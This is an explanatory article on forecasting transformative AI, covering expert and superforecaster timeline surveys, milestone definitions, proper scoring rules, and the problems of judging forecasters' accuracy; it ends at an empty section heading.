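# Forecasting Transformative AI: Expert Consensus and Its Outside Challengers

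## What is being forecast, and by whom?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers, economists, company heads and amateur forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive, or when AI will pass some milestone on the way, and their dates differ by decades.

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most cognitive work, would arrive in 2050. LEAP is a standing group of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs the panel and reported the forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Company heads talk about much earlier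 dates. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to remarks collected by the institute. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small independent research group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

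Some of this is plain disagreement. Some of it comes from people putting dates on different events.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages, which are capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people rely on it in widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when it has large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets or national security.

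Sarma and colleagues show that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. A laboratory might have the system in 2030, and firms might then spend fifteen years reorganising around it while regulators, insurers and customers adjust. Electricity followed roughly this pattern, with productivity gains across American manufacturing trailing the first adoption by two to four decades. AI could move faster, since software spreads over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system could help with its own installation.

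A single forecaster can give one date for when AI will be capable of most work and a later one for when it will actually do that work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. His median estimate for how long it will then take AI to actually do even half of those jobs is ten years. Adding two medians is not strictly valid, but it gives a date somewhere in the 2040s. Quoting only the 2034 date makes his views on the economy seem far more radical than they are.

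Economists separate the stages in a similar way. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, but most economists still expected growth close to its historical trend. The experts in the study disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would exist.

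### Four milestones and their thresholds

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions in 2016. Later modellers often made this comparison measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to leave out tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

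Full automation of labour, which comes from the same surveys, is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, again as a matter of feasibility. In the newest round, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The gap is unexpected because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for it, though they suspect that some respondents read adoption into the question about occupations despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

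AGI has no settled threshold, so a forecast date means little unless it specifies one. LEAP's demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The outlet Cybernews used a looser definition when it polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, requiring only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, states that 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. A small web poll is weak evidence, but its respondents clearly had a different kind of system in mind from the one the LEAP median refers to.

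For the LEAP question, panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists (the median was 80%), and then the year in which this would happen if it does. The 2050 figure is therefore a conditional forecast of expert opinion. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first gave 23% as the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out that 23% was the share of panelists whom respondents expected to choose that scenario.

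The AI Futures Project uses narrower and broader milestones of its own. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone covers one occupation, and Lifland and colleagues think it likely in 2027. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the system their 35–65% refers to, beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. It requires more skill than LEAP's AGI, yet their date is much earlier, a gap that the definitions don't explain. LEAP does require a commercial product, and its panelists answered six months before the November update, but the median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it comes this century.

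thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds several more events that people have in mind when they talk about AI "timelines". (The blogger behind the name is Zvi Mowshowitz.) One is the moment when humans drop out of AI research; another is the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### The forecasters

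The surveys of AI researchers choose participants by their publications. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading venues over the previous year. These researchers know the technology but, as the survey team points out, are not experts in forecasting. They also do not represent the whole field. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the newest round because those companies now publish less in those venues.

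Karger and colleagues recruited their economists from people who publish on AI and the economy, speakers at major conferences on the subject, and faculty at the top 100 departments. Company leaders are a separate group, who see unreleased systems before anyone else but also raise money based on their predictions.

Superforecasters are named for their past accuracy and need not know anything about AI. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical questions, most of which closed within a year. The organisers scored every answer by its squared distance from the outcome, and after each season they moved roughly the top 2% into elite teams. LEAP includes 60 superforecasters, and their median forecast for AGI is 2047.

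Anyone can forecast on open platforms such as Metaculus, which combines the probabilities users post, and Manifold, where users trade on outcomes. Independent writers such as Alexander and Mowshowitz publish forecasts with their reasoning under their own names or pen names, and readers decide whom to follow.

These groups overlap. Benjamin Todd, who writes independently about AI, has sat on the LEAP panel since August 2025 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A forecaster's group also predicts their answers less than one might think. Across the first three rounds of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, question by question. It found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance alone would produce, and did not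 find the popular split between sceptical economists and excitable engineers.

### Inside or outside, near or far

People arguing about "the experts" and "the contrarians" tend to conflate a forecaster's standing with how far the forecast is from the consensus. An outsider is a forecaster whose standing does not rest on a post in the institutions that people usually consult on the question. The consensus is the middle of a group's forecasts, usually the median, and a heterodox forecast is one that lies far from it in either direction, whoever makes it.

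Amodei is an insider, and his forecast was heterodox. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has a forecast that is heterodox in the opposite direction. He calculates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), which Karger and colleagues describe as the most sceptical view in the literature. Philippe Aghion, a French economist of comparable standing, is an insider closer to the middle, and he and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The median respondent in the Karger study expects American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual medium-run baseline.

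Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who work outside the institutions, forecast much faster progress than the consensus. Lifland shows that some heterodox forecasters have had their forecasts scored. The biography published with *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group known in 2025, listed him as first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. The superforecasters on LEAP are also mostly outsiders to AI, and their forecast as a group is three years from the expert median.

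The word "heterodox" describes forecasts better than people, as Todd's predictions show. He predicted higher scores than most of the panel on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large visible effect on GDP or employment by now. Whether a forecast is heterodox also depends on which consensus it is compared with. Alexander's forecast of 2034 is sixteen years earlier than the LEAP median but about a year from the Metaculus community's, which was near 2033 in early 2026 under a looser definition of AGI.

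### Two kinds of status quo forecast

Critics often accuse forecasters of defaulting to the status quo. This can mean a no-change forecast, in which the future looks like today, or a trend extrapolation, in which the present trend continues. For anything growing quickly, the two forecasts diverge almost immediately.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person would need for the task. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the system succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take a skilled person three hours, not that it works for three hours. The same system has a longer horizon at 50% success, so the rate has to be stated as well.

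On 20 April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and LEAP panelists predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which amounts to a doubling about every seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had just estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which, counting from 20 April, would give between 5.4 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The median forecasts therefore matched neither version of the status quo, since they had the horizon more than doubling but growing more slowly than the recent trend. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

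Forecasters who extrapolate "the trend" have to choose which trend to use. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older pace, and that he often put his own numbers halfway between the two.

The median LEAP expert predicted that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by 2030, while extrapolating the trend gave 6.8%. The expert forecast is closer to no change, but it implies more disruption because growth would fall below the trend.

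### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty here means that people who forecast transformative AI have no agreed model that leads from evidence to a date, and no record of comparable events to check one against. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have physical models they broadly agree on and thousands of past days to test them against.

Even within a single team, forecasters lack an agreed model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. They concede that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to such a system, or whether any finite horizon would. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he required from three years to one because a new model impressed him. In August, the most aggressive version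 of their model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. METR then published a report on Anthropic from which the group inferred exactly that factor. Mostly because of this one piece of evidence, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

The definition of transformative AI names two comparable events, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no one tracked the accuracy of forecasts for either.

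## How can forecasters' accuracy be compared?

Nobody can yet score a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2045, but researchers can score forecasts of smaller events, such as a benchmark result or an employment figure, and debate what the scores imply for the larger question. To score a forecast, they need a probability stated in advance and a rule for settling the question once the outcome is known (its resolution). They also need to choose a scoring formula, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

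### Scores that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. One simple rule sets her score to the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this rule to show how scoring can reward dishonesty. If she reports her beliefs honestly, her expected score is 0.54 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1). If she claims to be certain of sunshine, her expected score rises to 0.7.

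A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes scoring as a game in which a person states a probability distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the person receives a penalty that depends on both.

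Most forecasting research uses one of two strictly proper scoring rules. For a yes-or-no question, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (p − o)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower is better for both. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69 every time. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every Brier score, so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different studies.)

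Under both the Brier and log scores, a forecaster can expect to score best by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives with the sign reversed, as a reward. This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and (p − q)² is zero only if she reports q. Her expected log score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and differentiating shows that this is also lowest at p = q.

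The guarantee covers a forecaster's expected score, not her chance of finishing first. In a contest with a single prize, honest forecasters tend to place respectably without winning, while someone who pushes every probability towards 0 or 1 will usually do badly but occasionally come first.

According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the organisers of the American intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters accumulated Brier scores over time as well as over more than 200 questions, so a team gained by moving towards the right answer early. The article also reports that the winning team's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This cruder measure is easier to understand, but it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally good.

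### One event, two scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted events related to AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

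| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Log score | 3.77 | 2.45 |

Both groups scored far worse than a forecast of 50% would have. The superforecasters' Brier score is about 14% worse than the experts', while their log score is about 54% worse. The Brier gap is smaller because that score depends on the distance from the outcome, and both groups gave probabilities near 0 to an event that happened. The log gap depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

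The two scores diverge further for rarer events. If one forecaster gives 1% to something that happens and another gives 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the log score also has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens therefore gets an infinitely bad score, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast later.

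A single event is not enough to show, by either score, that 8.6% was the better estimate. Over a long series of similar questions, forecasts of 2.3% would get the better average score if such events happened less than about 5% of the time (the break-even rate is 5.5% for the Brier score and 4.8% for the log score). If the true probability were 4%, for example, 2.3% would be the better estimate, but the people who gave it would still get the worse score whenever the event happened.

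Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, takes many questions because chance has a large effect on small samples. If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty unrelated events a 10% probability, there is still about a one in eight chance that none of them will happen. Calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

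Which forecasters are more accurate can depend on how accuracy is measured. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how people would respond to 15 treatments in an experiment on effort. The experts did better as a group, but not when accuracy was measured by how well forecasters ranked the treatments.

### Quantities and dates

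Many forecasts are numbers, and the simplest way to score them is by their distance from the outcome. In the XPT, the median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, so they missed by $3 and $4. The median superforecaster also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

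Researchers can't directly average errors measured in different units, such as dollars and tonnes, so they need to put them on a common scale to calculate an overall score. The Forecasting Research Institute reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

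Errors in forecasting something that grows exponentially are often better measured as ratios. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will have a time horizon of 4 hours. If the outcome is 8 hours, the forecast is 4 hours too low. If the outcome is 2 hours, it is 2 hours too high. Both forecasts are off by a factor of two, but a score in hours would make underestimates of fast growth look worse than proportionally equal overestimates.

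A single number also hides how sure the forecaster was, so tournaments often ask for several percentiles of her distribution. Suppose she says there is a probability τ that the outcome will be below x, and the outcome is y. The standard penalty is τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) if it is below. At the 90th percentile, an outcome one unit too high costs 0.9 and an outcome one unit too low costs 0.1. She therefore does best by choosing an x that she thinks the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding. With a full distribution F, researchers can use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

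CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

Here 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold x, and 0 otherwise.

Forecasts of dates are harder to score because the event may not have happened by the time people want a score. No one can show in 2026 that a median of 2050 is wrong, but parts of the forecast become testable sooner. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and another gives 5%. If 2028 begins without AGI, their log scores on that question are 0.69 and 0.05, where lower is better. If AGI has arrived, they are 0.69 and 3.00. Early dates are tested first, and people who forecast late dates can look accurate for years simply because those dates haven't come. A fair comparison therefore has to score both groups on the same intermediate questions.

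### Something to beat

A Brier score of 0.12 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so researchers compare forecasters with baselines, which are forecasts anyone could produce by following a mechanical rule. The two usual baselines are the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. A common measure of skill is 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score), which is positive when the forecaster beats the baseline.

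A forecaster's skill score depends heavily on the baseline. The LEAP experts' median forecast is that the best 80% time horizon will rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. If the outcome is 6 hours, the no-change forecast would be off by two doublings and the experts by about 0.8, which gives the experts a skill of 0.6. Extrapolating a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 5.4 hours, which would be off by only 0.15 doublings, so the experts would score very badly against this baseline. Anyone who picks the trend after seeing the outcome can choose one that makes the baseline easy or hard to beat.

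Accuracy comparisons also depend on the mix of questions. Individual XPT forecasters did not beat either a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation on the 38 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A no-change forecast would have been much easier to beat if all the questions had been about AI benchmarks.

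Scores are also hard to compare because people rarely answer the same questions. Suppose one forecaster answers ten easy questions, on which the crowd averages a Brier score of 0.05, and she gets 0.06. Another answers ten hard ones, on which the crowd averages 0.40, and he gets 0.30. Her raw score is five times better than his, but he beat the crowd by 0.10 and she lost to it by 0.01. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, ranks people in its contests by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

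A fair comparison also has to account for timing, since a forecaster who answers the day before a question closes has an easier job than one who answered a year earlier. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* adapts an item-response model from educational testing, which estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Its version also accounts for when a person made each forecast and update.

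A weakness of relative scores is that they depend on who else took part. A forecaster can beat a careless crowd without being good, and one who copies a strong crowd's forecast scores about as well as the crowd while contributing nothing.

### Correlated questions

Several correct forecasts are weaker evidence of skill if they all depended on the same fact. The XPT had several questions on AI benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The outcomes depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so a person who guessed that correctly would have done well on most of these questions.

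Suppose each question's score has variance σ², and any two scores have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If the questions were unrelated, the variance would be σ²/n. The set therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of unrelated questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, the effective number of questions is 4/3.1, or about 1.3. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, about 1.4 here. Even a mild correlation greatly reduces the effective number in a larger set. If 38 questions had an average correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about eight independent ones.

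Nobody knows the true correlation between questions about AI, so these figures are illustrations. But a tournament with thousands of participants and four closely related questions is a small test of anyone's judgment about AI, because extra participants make the measure of the group's beliefs more precise without adding outcomes to check those beliefs against.

### Lucky hits

If 200 writers each make one bold prediction about AI with a 5% chance of being right by luck, ten will be right on average. Readers will then hear far more about those ten than about the other 190.

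During the 2010 football World Cup, an octopus named Paul "predicted" eight results correctly. Dan Gardner, a journalist who later co-wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, points out in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* that the odds of calling eight coin flips in a row are 1 in 256. Millions of people made predictions about the tournament, so some of them were bound to finish with perfect records by chance.

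A second hit on an unrelated question is much stronger evidence of skill. On average, only 0.5 of the 200 writers would get two hits by luck. Suppose that ten of the 200 have real skill, which gives them a 30% chance of a hit each time. About 24% of the writers with a hit after one round would be skilled, compared with about 65% of those with two hits after two rounds. If only two of the 200 were skilled, the share among those with two hits would be just 27%. The chance that a writer with two hits is skilled therefore depends on how common skill is in the whole group, which people seldom know. The second hit also adds little evidence if both came from the same belief about language models.

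The superforecasters passed a version of this test. A review on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, gives figures from Tetlock and Gardner's book. Accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, whereas luck alone would have produced a correlation near zero. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status.

Judging forecasters only on dramatic events creates a related problem. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate it with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster could know and a random part that nobody could. One simulated forecaster used the knowable part perfectly. Another, the extremist, took the same forecast and always added 2.5, a huge bias given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was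 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

Comparing forecasters only on the most extreme outcomes favors a person who always predicts disaster over a good forecaster who made no mistake. Those outcomes are mostly ones where chance had an unusually large effect, so any sensible forecast will fall short of them. Lerch and colleagues show that choosing cases by what people forecast, rather than by what happened, avoids this problem. For AI, this means collecting everything a person predicted about a subject before checking which predictions came true.

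### The economists who called it

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, tested whether people who correctly call extreme outcomes are good forecasters in general. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of professional economists. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, the survey data covered roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. Denrell and Fang compared each economist's record on these outcomes with that economist's overall accuracy.

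Among the economists surveyed, those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. Denrell (2013) said in an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes (six) also had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He ranked first in the survey that time, but 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

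NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who weigh all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, while people who overreact to one striking piece of evidence predict them often and are sometimes right.

An unsigned post on the investing site Daily Speculations fairly criticizes the study for using only three years of data. It also argues that the result follows from how the study measured accuracy, because people who make many extreme forecasts will naturally have large average errors (the post gives the correlation between extreme hits and average error as 0.53). This is largely true, but it supports Denrell and Fang's practical advice, because counting hits alone can't measure skill if the same habit produces both the hits and the errors.

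It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Inflation and interest rates rise and fall, and extreme values often don't last, whereas AI capabilities have mostly increased. A forecaster with a better model of that trend might be far from the consensus for years and right each time, and a study of three years of economic forecasts offers little guidance on that case. Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to come from luck than skill, but that depends on how common skill is and whether the predictions were independent.

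Critics can also select predictions after the fact. The journalist Keohane cites failed predictions by Nouriel Roubini, the economist who became famous for warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009, but it ended the year near $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. A few selected failures do not make a scored record, and neither does one famous success.

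### Vague predictions, scenarios and bets

Many claims about AI can't be scored without extra work. "AI will probably transform the economy in the coming years" has no threshold, date or probability. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.20 if "probably" meant 55%, but 0.01 if it meant 90%. The speaker and a hostile reader can each choose the interpretation that suits them later. Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027 has dates, but people could still argue about what counts as "almost everything".

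Scenarios raise a different problem because they are more specific. A story with twenty details, each 80% likely and independent of the others, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right, so a grader has to judge the details one by one. When authors grade their own scenario, as the AI Futures Project did with *AI 2027*, they decide which sentences count as predictions, how much each one matters and how to score near misses. Even if they are honest, they may favor their own forecast on every close call. However, they know what they meant, which an outsider may not.

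Authors can reduce the problem by publishing the list of claims and the grading rules with the scenario, and by having people who disagree with them do the grading. Scoring a rival forecast on the same claims also helps. A scenario that got 70% of its details right is impressive if the consensus forecast would have got 30%, but not if the consensus would have got 75%.

A public bet forces both sides to agree on terms and gives them a reason to care about the answer. It also puts a limit on what each side's estimate could be. Suppose a person stakes $100 to win $300 if AGI arrives by 2030. If both sides are betting only to make money, she must think the probability is at least 25%, and her opponent must think it is at most 25%. The bet doesn't show whether her estimate is 26% or 90%. If her estimate is 30% and she loses, it may still have been right, since it gave her a 70% chance of losing.

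Bets don't only reflect what people believe will happen. Some people bet for publicity or dislike risk, and money staked for ten years loses out on interest. Someone who expects transformative AI to kill everyone or make money worthless also has little reason to want a payout afterwards. The sceptic can instead pay now and collect a larger sum later if the world carries on as usual, but then the terms the other side accepts depend partly on how much they want cash today. Because one settled bet gives only a single outcome, a long list of bets on different questions would be much better evidence of accuracy, as long as it included the ones that people lost.

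### Questions that won't resolve in time

Researchers have proposed other ways to score forecasts on questions whose answers lie decades away. One is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters earn more for closer predictions. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and arrive at a sensible answer, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth.

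In the first of two studies, the team randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary proper score on questions that would resolve, or to a control group with no accountability for accuracy. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe how many deaths would have occurred without each policy, but the method produced a ranking of the policies while the pandemic was under way.

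One weakness that the method's inventors discuss is that forecasters can win without effort. Suppose three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and each wins a prize if all three agree. They could do serious modelling and settle on 500 million, but they would win the same prize if they all wrote down zero. The inventors show that this shortcut fails if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work.

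Private information is another problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other team doesn't know. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with finding an obscure article, but they help less with an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

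Reciprocal scoring can discourage heterodox forecasters from reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 but expects the other team's median to be 5%. She would score best by reporting 5%. If she is right about AGI, the most useful forecast in the group goes unreported. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other. But those records come mostly from short-run questions, and the randomised study also used questions that resolved. Reciprocal scoring can therefore check that people are working seriously and understand how careful peers think, but it can't detect an error that the peers share. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, argues for using it on long-range risks anyway, because even modest gains confined to the next one to five years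 could save many lives.

The other substitute is to leave the question open and have people settle it later by judgment. For LEAP's AGI question, the panel itself is the judge. The XPT relied on one person, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

A later vote takes account of events since the forecast, which reciprocal scoring doesn't. It also allows ordinary Brier and log scores, and lets researchers ask about things that no benchmark measures. But forecasters have to predict the voters' judgments as well as the technology. Voters may raise their standards as machines improve, or the panel's membership may change. LEAP's panelists also vote on a question they have forecast, so a panelist who forecast a late date has a small incentive to be slow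 to recognise AGI. Researchers could weaken that incentive by using a separate jury with a fixed written definition. They could also hold votes every year, which would partly test each forecast of an early date long before 2050.

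## What have surveys of AI researchers predicted?

AI researchers now expect machines that can do every human task much sooner than they did ten years ago. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. In the latest of the four surveys, that year was 2042. The surveys also contain good evidence that most researchers don't have a firm date in mind.

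### The surveys since 2012

Müller and Bostrom polled 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The AI Impacts definition is stricter because it requires every task, so one would expect its surveys to give later dates.

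| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 2040–2050 | about 27–37 | not asked |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey. That is the preliminary figure from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and Grace and colleagues later published 2060.)

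The predicted date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then shifted by thirteen years in a little over a year. Over that later period, AI Impacts expanded its sample from researchers published at two conferences to those published at six venues, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift. In 2023, 58% of respondents had published at the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

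The team ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and then removed people invited by mistake. The respondents answered seven months before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the 2042 date doesn't account for that result or any other development since the survey.

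All the HLMI dates from AI Impacts assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", such as a major war. The dates are for the arrival of a capability, and AI Impacts asked separately about what would follow. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The typical respondent therefore expects transformation to follow HLMI, but probably not right away.

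### Turning thousands of answers into one date

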